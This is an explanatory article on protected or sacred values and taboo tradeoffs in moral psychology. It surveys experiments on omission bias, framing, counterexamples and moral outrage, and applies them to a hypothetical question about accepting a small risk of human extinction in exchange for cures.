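# Protected values and public refusal to trade off human survival

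## What is a protected value, and what is a taboo tradeoff?

A protected value is a value that its holder refuses to trade for any amount of other goods, money above all. Psychologists began to write about such values in the 1990s, after researchers had stumbled on them while trying to do something else. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues, in *Attending to Moral Values*, trace the discovery to contingent valuation, a survey method for pricing things that no market sells. A survey might ask how large a tax cut a person would take as compensation for the loss of a nearby nature reserve, and some people replied that no amount would do. Human life and endangered species often draw the same reply. The survival of humanity looks like an even clearer case, and a single question brings out most of what is at issue:

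*Would you accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of human extinction in return for cures for most diseases?*

Some people will say yes. Others will say no because 1 in 1,000 is too high, but would take the cures at 1 in a million or 1 in 10 billion. Some will say no at any odds, and a few will decline to answer.

Only the answer "no at any odds" can express a protected value, and it does so only if the person would refuse however large the gain. Someone who turns down these cures at odds of one in ten billion but would accept those odds for a greater benefit just thinks the cures are too small a gain. A person who objects that the odds are too high is disagreeing about how much risk to accept, even if they would accept very little.

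Declining to answer is the hardest reply to interpret. Survey researchers use the term "protest responses", which in *What's bad is easy* (Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin, 2007) includes replies such as that all the money in the world would not make up for a loss. But people also decline for more ordinary reasons. *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* (Poliquin, 2010) distinguishes people who are unable to compare two very different things from those who are unwilling to. Researchers can't tell which of these a blank answer means without asking a follow-up question.

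### What 1 in 1,000 means

Extinction risk is the probability that humanity dies out, over a stated period or from a stated cause. In the question above, the cause is whatever produces the cures, and the risk is added to any that humanity already faces. If a thousand worlds like this one took the offer, about one would lose everybody, and the other 999 would get the cures without harm. The expected number of deaths is eight million, but the actual number would be either zero or the whole population of roughly eight billion, in which case no later generations would be born.

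A small risk becomes large when it is taken repeatedly. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) point out that a policy turns a probability into a frequency. If a policy accepts a 10% chance of losing a species each time, a species will be lost in about one decision out of ten. Humanity can die out only once, but if it accepted a hundred independent offers that each carried a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction, its chance of dying out would be about 9.5%. After about 700 offers, the chance would pass one half. A person might therefore accept one such offer and still oppose a standing policy of accepting them.

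### Definition and detection

In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) defined protected values as "those that resist trade-offs with other values, particularly economic values", a definition that later studies adopted. They traced these values to deontological rules, which are rules about which actions are right or wrong regardless of their consequences. From this they predicted several other traits, including anger at the thought of a trade, and in five studies these traits tended to accompany the refusal to trade. The definition requires only the refusal, so someone who calmly rejects every offer still holds a protected value.

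Other psychologists prefer the term "sacred value". Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, apply it to any value that a moral community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance" and so refuses to compare with ordinary goods. Baron and Spranca's definition refers to an individual instead of a community, but both definitions centre on the refusal to trade, and researchers mostly treat the terms as synonyms.

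To find out who holds a protected value, researchers describe an action, such as cutting down acres of old-growth forest, and offer three replies. In the version that Iliev and colleagues reproduce, the replies run roughly as follows:

- I do not oppose this.
- This is acceptable if the benefits are great enough.
- This is not acceptable, no matter how great the benefits.

Anyone who picks the last reply counts as holding a protected value on that issue. In 1996, Lim and Baron asked students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States about 20 actions chosen to evoke such refusals, and 54.5% of all responses were that the action "should not be allowed under any circumstances". In *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, Hanselmann and Tanner (2008) instead asked respondents to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with statements such as that the thing in question is one "that we should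 not sacrifice, no matter what the benefits". This kind of scale treats protection as a matter of degree, which probably fits some people better than a yes or a no.

Three replies are too few when the harm is only a risk. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to imagine they were regulators deciding on a genetically engineered wheat that might kill a few consumers or wipe out wild species. Respondents could say that the wheat was acceptable if the probability of harm was low enough, that it was acceptable only if there was no harm, or that it would be acceptable if everyone were certain of no harm, but "we could never be certain". In this experiment, Baron and Leshner counted "only if there is no harm" as a protected value, but not "we could never be certain". In their next experiment, on ten issues ranging from animal extinction to the decay of old paintings, they counted both. Researchers therefore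 partly decide what counts as a protected value. Their choice could matter a good deal for human extinction, since a person may reject every stated risk simply because nobody can check that the true risk is as low as stated.

These questionnaires all record what people say, and Tetlock and colleagues note that people's actual choices may contradict it. Baron and Leshner accept this but still think the statements are important, because people may want public decisions to rest on the values they hold on reflection, even if they don't live up to those values themselves.

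### A refusal without a price

Economists represent a person's willingness to trade one good for another with an indifference curve, a line that joins all the combinations of the two goods that the person finds equally good. The slope of the curve is the rate at which one good makes up for the loss of the other. Poliquin explains that the curve cannot be drawn for a protected good because this rate is infinite. Willingness to accept is the smallest compensation for which a person would agree to a loss or a risk. For the same reason, no finite amount is enough when the loss or risk involves a value the person protects.

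A little algebra connects this to the opening question. Let *B* be the gain a person sees in the cures and *L* the loss that person sees in extinction, both measured from the way things are now, and let *p* be the chance of extinction. Someone who weighs outcomes by their probability accepts when

(1 − *p*)*B* > *pL*, or equivalently *L*/*B* < (1 − *p*)/*p*.

At *p* = 1 in 1,000, the right-hand side of the second inequality is 999, so a person who says yes regards extinction as less than 999 times as bad as the cures are good. A person who refuses at 1 in 1,000 but accepts at one in a million puts the ratio somewhere between 999 and 999,999. This person is extremely averse to extinction but still accepts a tradeoff. Refusing at every *p* above zero is inconsistent with any finite *L*/*B*, because (1 − *p*)/*p* grows without limit as *p* approaches zero.

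A person who refuses such a tradeoff need not have an infinite value in mind. The calculation that implies one assumes that people multiply values by probabilities, and Baron and Leshner allow that they may not, or that they may treat a very small probability as zero. A refuser may also be following a rule such as "thou shalt not kill", rejecting every option that puts humanity at risk and comparing gains only among the remaining options. Either way, refusals are a problem for surveys. If 999 respondents each ask for $1,000 and one says that no sum would be enough, the average willingness to accept is infinite, so one person's answer determines the result. If two people hold conflicting absolute values, the method yields no decision.

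### Routine, taboo and tragic tradeoffs

Whether a choice offends people depends on what is being traded for what. Tetlock and colleagues distinguish three kinds of tradeoff. A routine tradeoff is between two ordinary goods, as when someone pays a cleaner. A taboo tradeoff sets a protected value against an ordinary good. In their example, a hospital administrator can either pay $1,000,000 for a liver transplant that will save a five-year-old boy or spend the money on better equipment and higher salaries. A tragic tradeoff has a protected value on both sides, as when the administrator has one liver and two dying boys. People tend to be outraged if the administrator even hesitates over the taboo choice, but they consider it proper to hesitate over which boy to save.

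A tradeoff's category depends on the chooser as well as the scenario. Hanselmann and Tanner intended the choice between a job with a higher salary and one with ten more days of holiday a year to be routine. But their Swiss students gave the holidays an average sacredness rating of 3.92 on a seven-point scale, only slightly below the roughly 4.1 they gave the options in the tragic scenarios. The researchers had not expected this. The scenario cast the respondent as a family's sole provider, and some parents apparently see time off as more than an ordinary job benefit.

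The opening question is ambiguous in the same way. Cures for most diseases would save many lives, and life is among the things people most often protect, so a respondent who thinks of the patients faces something close to a tragic tradeoff. If the benefit were instead a doubling of everyone's income, the choice would be a taboo tradeoff, even though the risk is the same. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with violating a sacred value once someone has redescribed the violation as a routine or tragic choice. A survey about extinction risk may therefore get different answers depending on how it describes the benefit.

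### Refusals that only look absolute

A very strong preference can lead someone to refuse a tradeoff, just as a protected value can. One way to tell them apart is to keep raising the gain or lowering the risk and see whether the answer ever changes. There is also some evidence that the two differ in kind. Lim and Baron asked whether an action is worse if twice as many people do it. People who opposed the action but would allow it for a great enough benefit answered yes half the time, compared with only 36% of the time for people whose opposition was absolute, although the latter felt more strongly about the issue. If a protected value were just the strongest form of opposition, one would expect the second figure to be higher than the first.

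A person may also turn down the cures out of distrust, refusing them from a company that stands to profit but accepting the same offer from a body with nothing to gain. Someone else may trust the source's honesty but believe that the real odds are nearer 1 in 10. That person disagrees about a fact, and better evidence could in principle change their answer to yes. Baron and Leshner tried to rule out both problems in the wheat questionnaire by telling respondents to suppose that the estimates came from the most objective source they could imagine, such as scientists with no financial interest. It is uncertain whether respondents manage to suppose this, and it seems a lot to ask for a risk like extinction, which has no track record to consult.

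In practice, distrust and protected values also tend to occur together. Lim and Baron asked people whether they agreed that those who claim anyone needs to do such a thing are really just looking out for their own interests. Among people who opposed an action, 85% of those with a protected value agreed, compared with 60% of those without one. So a suspicious answer does not prove that a person lacks a protected value, and a survey has to ask separately about the offer, the source and the odds to distinguish distrust from protection.

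### Causing a risk and preventing one

Someone who placed infinite value on survival should spend all their time and money protecting it. Almost nobody does. For example, a parent who would give anything for a sick child still does not break into a closed pharmacy to get a thermometer. Iliev and colleagues doubt that infinite value is even a coherent idea.

Baron and Spranca's account removes much of the puzzle, because a rule about actions demands far less than an infinite value placed on an outcome. People who hold a protected value for forests say that they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would make no difference to any tree, because they refuse to take part. Similarly, a person can without contradiction reject the 1 in 1,000 offer outright and also vote against a tax to pay for asteroid detection. *Protected values and omission bias* (Ritov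 and Baron, 1999) reports three experiments that support this reading. In them, protected values were associated with a stronger omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal or greater harm from not acting. In one scenario of this type, opening a dam would save 20 species of fish but kill off 2 others downstream, and a fair number of people with protected values would leave the dam shut.

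*Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* (Tanner and Medin, 2004) found that in environmental scenarios, protected values were tied more often to a duty to act than to a ban on acting, the reverse of the pattern above. A person who thinks of human survival in that way would refuse the gamble and also feel obliged to work against dangers that nobody chose. Answering "No at any odds" to the gamble doesn't show how much that person would give up to make extinction less likely, which needs a separate question.

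## How do people with protected values choose, and do they hold firm?

A person who says "no at any odds" makes a claim about every possible offer. Psychologists have tested such claims by giving refusers choices in which refusing also causes harm, and by asking them to reconsider. Most of this work starts from Baron and Spranca's 1997 theory.

### A rule about what one may do

Baron and Spranca thought of protected values as rules about action, so they expected people who hold them to show five traits besides refusing trade-offs.

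Quantity insensitivity means judging a violation equally wrong however much of the protected thing is at stake. If the rule is that nobody may wipe out a species, wiping out one breaks it, and wiping out a hundred may seem no worse. To measure this, Baron and Spranca asked whether it was equally wrong for an action to happen a given number of times or twice as often, and whether the larger number was worse. In one of their examples, which Iliev and colleagues repeat, an opponent of abortion might object to public spending on family planning programmes that carry out abortions, even if the programmes reduced the total number of abortions.

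Agent relativity means people feel more responsible for what they do themselves, or what others do in their name, than for the same thing done elsewhere. One test was whether people felt more obliged to stop their own government from allowing something than to stop a foreign government, if they had equal influence over both. Moral obligation means the rule binds everyone, including those who reject it. The last two traits are anger at the thought of a trade and denial that any trade is necessary. Denial makes sense as wishful thinking, because an absolute rule is much easier to keep if one believes circumstances never force anyone to break it.

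These traits are only correlated with refusal to trade, so there can be exceptions, and Baron and Spranca's data contain one. In their fifth experiment, they asked people how much they would pay to save endangered species at different probabilities of success. Baron and Leshner report that people with a protected value for species responded less to the probability than others did, but still responded somewhat.

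### The same traits in three countries

Lim and Baron also looked for these traits in their survey of 58 students in Malaysia, 90 in Singapore and 66 in the United States. The students said whether they agreed with statements about each action. The table compares actions that students opposed absolutely with actions that they opposed but would allow for a great enough benefit.

| Statement | Opposed, with exceptions | Opposed absolutely |
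|---|---|---|
| It is wrong to invest in a company or government that does this | 51% | 84% |
| This would be wrong even in a country where everyone approved | 62% | 87% |
| People have a duty to try to stop this, whether or not they think so | 58% | 83% |
| Thinking about this makes me angry (average, 1 to 7) | 3.25 | 4.29 |

Students who opposed an action absolutely were angrier than the rest, but those who opposed it with exceptions were only about as angry as those who did not oppose it at all (3.29).

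The evidence for quantity insensitivity is weaker. More than a third of absolute opponents said that an action was worse if twice as many people did it. Averaging each student's answers first and separating the countries also shrinks the 14-point gap between absolute opponents and those who allowed exceptions. The gap was then nine points in Malaysia and in Singapore, but only three in the United States (39% against 42%).

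Some people may call a value absolute only to strengthen their position in an argument, but this doesn't seem to explain most refusals. Lim and Baron tested the idea by asking whether it was all right to exaggerate one's opposition in public discussion. Students agreed somewhat more often about actions they opposed absolutely (50% against 43%), but the pattern was reversed for nearly half of the actions, and there was no significant difference in the Malaysian sample.

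The three countries had about the same proportion of protected answers, but their students protected different things. Only 9% of the Singaporeans said that banning offensive art should never be allowed, compared with 28% of the Malaysians and 37% of the Americans. For fishing with explosives that damage coral reefs, 78% of the Malaysians said it should never be allowed, compared with 51% of the Americans. Lim and Baron point out that most of the differences match government policy or local concerns, and that Singapore, for instance, had banned art and publications. They came up with these explanations after seeing the answers, so they are best treated as guesses. In the United States, women gave protected answers 68% of the time and men 42%, but the two Asian samples showed no significant difference between the sexes.

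All the respondents were students, and the paper probably never went through journal review, since Baron lists it among those he has made public only on the web. Still, it gives some reason to think that people in quite different societies hold protected values of much the same form, though not that they protect the same things. Researchers would have to ask people in all three countries whether they would protect human survival.

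### When refusing costs more lives

A rule against doing harm may require its holder to let a greater harm happen. Psychologists found omission bias in people generally before anyone connected it with protected values. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, found that people often rated a harmful omission as less immoral than a harmful act with the same intentions, motives and consequences. People also tended to think that an omission does not cause the outcome. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, found people unwilling to give a hypothetical child a vaccine that could kill, even when the disease was much more likely to kill.

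In 1999, Ritov and Baron asked whether the tendency was stronger in people with protected values. In one scenario, an epidemic will kill 1,000 children. A vaccine would prevent all these deaths but kill 100 children. Respondents said whether they would use the vaccine, then gave the largest number of vaccine deaths at which they would still use it.

Someone who wanted only to minimize deaths would answer 999. Dividing the answer by 1,000 gives a threshold between 0 and 1, and a lower threshold means a stronger omission bias. A person who answers 100 has a threshold of 0.1 and would not use a vaccine that killed 101 children, even though 899 more children would die without it. A few respondents would not use a vaccine that killed even one child.

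The tendency was indeed stronger in people with protected values. Baron and Leshner later found the same thing with 63 people and eight scenarios, and their figures give an idea of the size of the effect. Across people, the correlation between the average threshold and the number of protected values was −0.35, which is moderate. Average thresholds in their groups ran from about 0.4 to 0.5 at the outset. Respondents in general, then, would stop acting once the act did around half as much harm as doing nothing, and a protected value lowered that point further. (Whether any of this deserves the name "bias" is disputed.)

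Ritov and Baron also found that people are less willing to trade away a protected value for a gain than to avert a loss. For example, some people would not destroy a forest for economic growth but would to prevent an economic decline. Baron and Leshner note that it is easy to describe the same change either way. Cures for most diseases could count as a gain in health or as the end of an ongoing loss, and a person might refuse a small extinction risk in exchange for them under the first description but accept it under the second.

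### Protected values that call for action

Tanner and Medin doubted that protected values were mainly prohibitions. They thought the usual scenarios biased the results toward inaction, because respondents can easily show a preference for inaction by giving a low threshold, but can show a preference for action only by offering to do more harm than they prevent. For example, hardly anyone would cut down more than 1,000 square miles of forest to save 1,000.

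The researchers wanted a choice in which acting and doing nothing were equally attractive, so they adapted a well-known problem by Tversky and Kahneman. In the original problem, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. People tend to prefer the certain option when the outcomes are described as lives saved and the gamble when the same outcomes are described as lives lost, which psychologists call a framing effect.

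Tanner and Medin made one option an act and the other the result of doing nothing. In one scenario, a refinery has contaminated a village's drinking water, putting 720 children at risk. With a vaccination programme, 240 children will certainly stay healthy. Without it, there is a one-third chance that all of them will stay healthy and a two-thirds chance that none will. Other respondents read a version in which vaccination was the gamble, or one that described damage to health instead of health saved. The two options always had the same expected outcome, so there was no reason to prefer acting on that basis.

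Seventy-eight students at Northwestern University responded to four such scenarios. Those with many protected values chose to act 66% of the time, and those with few did so 45% of the time. Students with few protected values also showed the usual framing effect. When the scenario described what could be saved, they chose to act 69% of the time if the outcome of acting was certain and 13% if it was a gamble. When it described losses, they chose to act 31% of the time if the outcome was certain and 69% if it was a gamble. Students with many protected values chose to act 56% to 80% of the time, depending on the version, and the wording made no significant difference. In explaining their choices, they mentioned a duty to act more often than the other students did, but mentioned prohibitions no more often.

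The two teams measured different things, which may explain why this result appears to contradict Ritov and Baron. Ritov and Baron counted people who said a harmful action was unacceptable however great the benefits, while Tanner and Medin counted people who said others should take a helpful action, such as installing filters or vaccinating children, "no matter how small the benefits". It isn't very surprising that people who said one should always vaccinate went on to choose vaccination. Their immunity to framing is more surprising, although it may have the same source, since a person who has already decided to act has less reason to attend to how the outcomes are worded. The groups were also small, with 31 students who held many protected values and 21 who held few.

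Tanner and Medin's better argument comes from an unpublished study they ran with a colleague. Using Ritov and Baron's method, they again found that protected values were associated with more omission bias. But when asked for their reasons, people rarely mentioned a prohibition. Someone who would not give up 100 square miles of national park to save 1,000 square miles of other forest might say that the park had a history, or that there was a duty to defend parks against logging companies. If such reasons are typical, some answers that seem to follow a rule against acting actually reflect a judgment that the two things are not equivalent.

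A person who felt a duty to keep humanity alive might still accept a risky technology if it removed a larger danger, such as a pandemic, and would probably think it wrong to refuse.

### Two ways of asking about the same dam

The way researchers collect answers can change what they find, even when the scenario stays the same. In the clearest case, Bartels and Medin (2007, *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*) gave 74 students three of Ritov and Baron's scenarios, including the one in which opening a dam would save 20 species of fish and kill 2 others downstream.

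Half of the students followed Ritov and Baron's procedure, in which they said whether they would open the dam and then gave the largest number of extinctions at which they would still open it. The other half answered five yes-or-no questions, adapted from a study of vaccination by Connolly and Reb, about whether they would open the dam if that killed 2, 6, 10, 14 or 18 species. The score was the highest number a student accepted divided by 20, so a student who said yes up to 10 species and no to 14 would score 0.5. In both procedures, Bartels and Medin interpreted a higher score as greater sensitivity to quantity.

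With the first procedure, students who protected more of the relevant values had lower scores (a correlation of −0.57), as Ritov and Baron had found. With the second, they had higher scores (a correlation of 0.38). Protected values on unrelated subjects, such as late abortion or jailing people for their political views, did not reliably correlate with scores under either procedure. That suggests the effect came from caring about the particular fish or forests rather than from a general habit of thinking in rules.

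Bartels and Medin attribute the reversal to attention. Asking "would you open the dam?" makes people think about whether it is acceptable to kill any fish at all. A list of five numbers makes them think about how many fish die, and it also implies that the researcher expects some tradeoff. People who care most about fish will then care most about the difference between 6 dead species and 14. Bartels and Medin credit the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with comparing this to selling an heirloom. Its owner may be reluctant to sell at any price, but once the owner decides to sell, respect for the heirloom is a reason to insist on the best price.

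There are reasons to be cautious about this appealing explanation. Only 37 students answered each version. Bartels and Medin also report Baron's objection that the highest and lowest scores may not measure sensitivity to quantity. A student who would open the dam at all five levels gets the top score, even though the number of fish never changed the answer. Such a student may just feel strongly that one ought to do something, as Tanner and Medin's students did. Worse, Iliev and colleagues, who include both Bartels and Medin, report that Baron and Ritov failed to reproduce the reversal in an internet experiment, and that they do not know why. Of Bartels and Medin's two findings, only the link between protected values and omission bias is well established. Baron and Ritov found it again in the chapter that reports the failed attempt, *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments*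 (2009).

Other experiments give some support to the idea about attention. Iliev and colleagues describe experiments in which Sachdeva and Medin worded a question about quantity in two ways. When asked whether it was less wrong for a harmful thing to happen than for twice as much of it to happen, people with protected values gave an answer sensitive to quantity 38% of the time, and other people 48%. When asked whether the larger amount was worse, people with protected values did so 84% of the time, and other people 74%. The two questions are logically the same. However, Lim and Baron had also asked whether more was "worse", and their absolute opponents agreed only 36% of the time, perhaps because the question was about the number of people who do something rather than the amount of harm. Either way, wording alone can't explain all of the results.

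Bartels (2008) varied whether people judged one decision or two. In one pair, an official gives a vaccine that he knows will kill 480 children, and another official withholds it and 600 children die. People who read about a single decision were less likely to approve of the harmful act if they held a relevant protected value. When both decisions appeared on one page, people with and without protected values strongly preferred the one with fewer deaths.

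In surveys on extinction, a question such as "Is it ever acceptable to risk human extinction?" will probably produce more refusals than a list of probabilities would. Neither format is neutral, because the question draws attention to the act, while the list implies that some risk must be acceptable.

### What happens when people look for exceptions

Baron and Leshner tested whether protected values would survive a direct challenge. They suspected that many people who say they would never trade off a value have not thought of the cases in which they would.

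In the first experiment, interviewers asked 50 students about 13 situations, such as buying clothes made by young children or piping a town's water through lead. The students called 57% of the situations unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. They were then asked to think of benefits that would make each of these acceptable. They managed this for about half of their protected values, but only about 10% of the protected answers changed. The most widely protected values were also among the hardest to find exceptions to. The lead pipes were ruled out by 88% of students, and only 39% of those could think of an exception. Eating tuna from boats that kill dolphins was ruled out by 28%, and 79% of those could think of one.

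Baron and Leshner's second experiment, with 50 people, allowed for the possibility that "never" is shorthand for a more careful position. People could reply that exceptions are imaginable but don't occur in real life, or that exceptions do occur but people are so bad at recognising them that a strict rule works better. Together, these two replies made up only 13.5% of the answers. In 38% of cases, people still said they could not imagine any situation in which the action was acceptable.

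In a third experiment, which combined the wider choice of replies with the challenge, people found counterexamples to about a third of the values they were defending. They gave up the protected value 40% of the time when they found a counterexample, compared with 5% when they didn't. But the overall proportion of protected values fell only from 57% to 54%, partly because some people became stricter on the items that nobody had challenged.

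The fourth experiment has the cleanest comparison, because some of the 63 participants had to think of counterexamples for only half of their eight items. On those items, protected answers fell from 48% to 34%. On the other items, they went from 46% to 47%, so finding exceptions to some values did not lead people to doubt the rest. In most of the counterexamples, people gave up some of a thing to save more of the same thing, such as one species for several species. Only nine of the counterexamples to protected values involved a different kind of benefit. This matters because someone who would sacrifice some lives to save more lives may still refuse to sacrifice lives for money. Baron and Leshner suggest that their earlier questions, which were all about like-for-like trades, may have prompted people to think of similar examples.

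For human survival, there may be no ordinary like-for-like exception, because there is only one humanity to save. The nearest equivalent would be accepting a small extinction risk to avoid a bigger one. Someone who agreed to that would have made an exception to "no at any odds", but their choice would not show that they would accept an extinction risk to gain cures.

Baron and Leshner also asked what happens when two protected values conflict. Fifty-two people imagined being president of the United States and having to choose which of two programmes to cut, such as famine relief or the protection of endangered species. In about two thirds of the conflicts between protected values, people did not think it immoral to cut either programme to spare the other. They said that "choices like this can always be avoided" more often than in ordinary conflicts (23% against 12%). This fits Baron and Spranca's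 prediction about denial, though most people did not deny the conflict.

The description of protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held" seems too strong for the experiments with counterexamples. Depending on the experiment, people gave up between a tenth and a third of the protected answers they reconsidered and kept the rest.

### Very small risks

People compromised on their protected values more readily when Baron and Leshner made the harm improbable. The researchers tested this with a questionnaire about genetically engineered wheat. It covered four possible harms, from stomach aches to the extinction of several species, and three possible benefits, from lower costs for American farmers to halving child malnutrition in the world's poorest countries. For every combination of harm and benefit, respondents said whether they would approve the wheat at different probabilities of each.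 Anyone who would accept no harm at all counted as having a protected value.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which people approved the wheat when the benefit was certain.

| Probability of harm | No protected value | Protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 85.5% | 43.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72.4% | 28.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50.6% | 9.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 33.7% | 7.5% |

People with a protected value had in effect said they would accept no chance of harm, yet they approved the wheat in 43% of cases when the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million. Their approval at the lowest risk dropped to 13.4% if the benefit had only a 10% chance of happening. People expressed a protected value in 30% of cases when the benefit was cheaper farming, but in 19% when it was more grain for countries with shortages or less child malnutrition. By the usual definition, a value that someone gives up when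 the benefit is large enough is not a protected value.

The right-hand column also shows that people with a protected value often held firm. In more than half of the cases, they turned down a guaranteed benefit that carried a risk of 1 in 10 million. At the smallest probability in the study, they approved the wheat only half as often as people without such values, although Iliev and colleagues summarise the experiment by saying that people with protected values behaved much like everybody else at sufficiently small probabilities.

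In a final experiment, Baron and Leshner varied the amount of harm as well as its probability. They asked 52 people about ten issues, such as the extinction of an animal species, with 1, 5, 25 or 125 occurrences of the harm. People with protected values would allow the harm more than half of the time if there was a 1 in 10 million chance of a single occurrence. They became less willing as the number of occurrences grew, and the number affected them about as much as it affected people without protected values, which is evidence against quantity insensitivity.

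The design of these two experiments may exaggerate how flexible people are. Respondents saw all 16 combinations together, which resembles the list format that Bartels and Medin think directs attention to consequences. The questionnaires also did not let people rate a worse option above a better one. People could give the same answer to everything, but if they varied their answers, even out of boredom, they had to do so in the direction that Baron and Leshner expected. The order of the questions seems to have mattered too. In the final experiment, people with protected values would allow the harm in 36% of cases if they rated the risks first, but in 18% if they first stated their values. People who had just said that something should never be allowed seem to have tried to be consistent.

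### From wheat to human survival

These two experiments are the closest laboratory research comes to the question of whether people would accept a tiny risk of extinction. Based on their results, some people who say "no at any odds" would probably accept a risk of 1 in 10 million if a survey offered it with a large and certain benefit, though it is just as likely that many would still refuse. A survey that stops at 1 in 1,000 can't separate these groups, because hardly anybody with a protected value accepted the wheat at that level either.

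None of these harms was human extinction, however. In the deadliest version of the wheat scenario, one in every million people who eat the wheat will die, which would mean 8,000 deaths if all eight billion people ate it. A 1 in 10 million chance of 8,000 deaths comes to 0.0008 expected deaths, while the same chance of human extinction comes to 800. Using the 43% as a forecast for extinction at the same odds therefore means comparing risks that differ by a factor of a million. For the wheat to cause 800 expected deaths, the probability of harm would have to be 1 in 10, and at that level people with protected values approved the wheat in only 7.5% of cases. But that figure covers all four harms, including the stomach aches, and nobody knows whether people think about extinction in terms of expected deaths.

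Most of the other differences would make people more reluctant to gamble with human survival. If the wheat turned out badly, the regulator could withdraw it and nearly everyone would still be alive to enjoy the cheaper food, whereas after extinction nobody could correct the mistake or receive the benefit. The respondents and everyone they care about would also be among the dead, while in the experiment they were deciding mostly for strangers. But people might value cures for most diseases more than any of the wheat's three benefits, and respondents gave way more often when the benefit was greater.

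A yes would also be harder to interpret. A person who accepts a 1 in 10 million risk may have weighed it against the benefit, or may have rounded it down to zero and so not knowingly traded anything. Baron and Leshner ran their final experiment partly because of this problem. If people had ignored the tiny risks, their answers at those odds should have been the same whether one species would die out or 125. Varying the amount of harm therefore gives researchers some way to check for rounding, but they can't do this with human extinction because it doesn't come in different amounts.

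## Why does the mere offer of a trade cause outrage?

People who hold a protected value often refuse a trade and get angry that anyone proposed it. Baron and Spranca listed this anger among the traits of protected values, but a rule against trading doesn't explain it very well, since a vegetarian can follow a strict rule and still politely decline a steak. Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, give a fuller explanation that starts from the relationships between people.

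### Four forms of relationship

Fiske and Tetlock think that people relate to one another in four basic ways, and that each way allows only certain kinds of comparison.

| Form | Comparison that makes sense | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Communal sharing | Who belongs and who doesn't | A family looking after a sick child |
| Authority ranking | Who comes before whom, but not by how much | Officers and recruits in an army |
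| Equality matching | How many turns or favours one side owes | A car pool |
| Market pricing | Ratios, such as a price or a wage | Buying a house |

A dinner can be part of any of these relationships. People hug their mother after Thanksgiving dinner, return a colleague's invitation, pay a restaurant, and perhaps feel more loyal to a president who invites them to a state dinner. Someone who asks their mother for the bill is treating her like a restaurant. She might take it as a joke, but she would be hurt if they insisted.

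Proposing a trade can offend people even when the comparison is easy to make. Suppose four people take turns driving to work, and a fifth asks to join. She has a Mercedes, so she proposes to drive every eighth time instead of every fifth. People weigh comfort against cost in much the same way when they buy a car, but her proposal still seems rude because the group shares the driving equally, and she is asking to drive less in exchange for providing a more comfortable car.

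Fiske and Tetlock explain the offence with the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea of constitutive incommensurability, which holds that part of valuing certain goods is refusing to exchange them for money. A mother who will nurse her sick child only for $30 an hour, payable when the child turns 21, is no longer acting as a mother. A better offer doesn't help, because the insult is that there is a price at all. Fiske and Tetlock write that "to compare is to destroy", meaning that even considering the offer does some damage.

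Which things belong to which relationship depends on the society. In much of rural Burkina Faso, friends and neighbours will help to build a house without pay, but expect food or beer and the same help in return. An offer of pay would insult them, although some of them work for wages elsewhere. In nineteenth-century West Africa, it was respectable to discuss how many brass rods to give for a wife or a slave, but ridiculous to ask the price of a millet field. So we need to know how a society classifies a thing before the theory can explain why putting a price on it offends people. Fiske and Tetlock expect people to argue about new questions by analogy with familiar cases. The risk of extinction from a new technology is probably such a question.

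Fiske and Tetlock also predict how strong the reaction will be. They rank the four forms in the order of the table and suggest that people mind more the further down the table someone moves a thing. People mind most when someone puts a price on a thing that belongs to communal sharing. Moving a thing up the table is usually harmless, so one can buy a birthday present, for example, although it is crass to sell one.

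This ranking was a hypothesis, and some later figures fit it badly. For *What's bad is easy*, Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin asked 719 students in Texas how willing they would be to accept a tax cut in return for each of three plans, from 1 (never) to 10 (definitely). One plan left a dangerous road as it was because officials thought $20 million was too much to pay for each life saved. Another let soldiers pay to avoid being sent to fight abroad. Under the ranking, pricing lives should be the worse offence, because Fiske and Tetlock treat military service as an equal obligation, only one step away from the market. But the students were less willing to accept the soldiers' plan (4.00) than the road plan (4.68). The plans also differed in other ways, so this isn't a fair test of the ranking.

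### Moral outrage and moral cleansing

Tetlock and colleagues define moral outrage as a harsh judgement of someone's character, combined with anger or contempt and a wish to punish. People may direct it at anyone who entertains the forbidden thought, and even at those who tolerate such thinking in others. Moral cleansing means reaffirming a value after exposure to a thought that threatens it. Tetlock and colleagues predicted that people would feel tainted, and so want to cleanse themselves, even if they had considered a taboo tradeoff only for a moment before rejecting it.

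For their first experiment, they recruited 127 students from political groups at an American university between 1991 and 1994. They could classify 90 of them as libertarians, conservatives, liberals or socialists. The students judged five ordinary purchases, such as food and legal defence, and nine taboo ones, which American law forbids or many people find offensive, including votes, body parts for transplants, and the adoption rights to orphans. On an index built from seven-point ratings, outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo purchases and 2.68 for the ordinary ones.

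The libertarians were barely annoyed by any of the trades and directed most of their anger at "moral busy bodies" who want to restrict trade. The socialists found even the ordinary purchases more offensive than the other groups. There were only 12 libertarians and 14 socialists, but the results are roughly what we would expect if outrage depends on what a person thinks should be for sale.

To measure cleansing, the researchers asked the students whether they would volunteer to fight a fictitious ballot proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Some students answered before judging the list of purchases and others afterwards. Liberals were keener to help if they had already judged the list (5.68 against 4.35 out of 7), and so were conservatives (5.46 against 4.48). The order made no difference to the libertarians, who thought such sales were a good idea, or to the socialists, who were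 strongly opposed either way.

Tetlock and colleagues admit that these students may not have felt tainted. Reading about a market in babies may just have convinced them that the threat was real and that somebody ought to oppose it. The experiment also measured only what the students said they would do.

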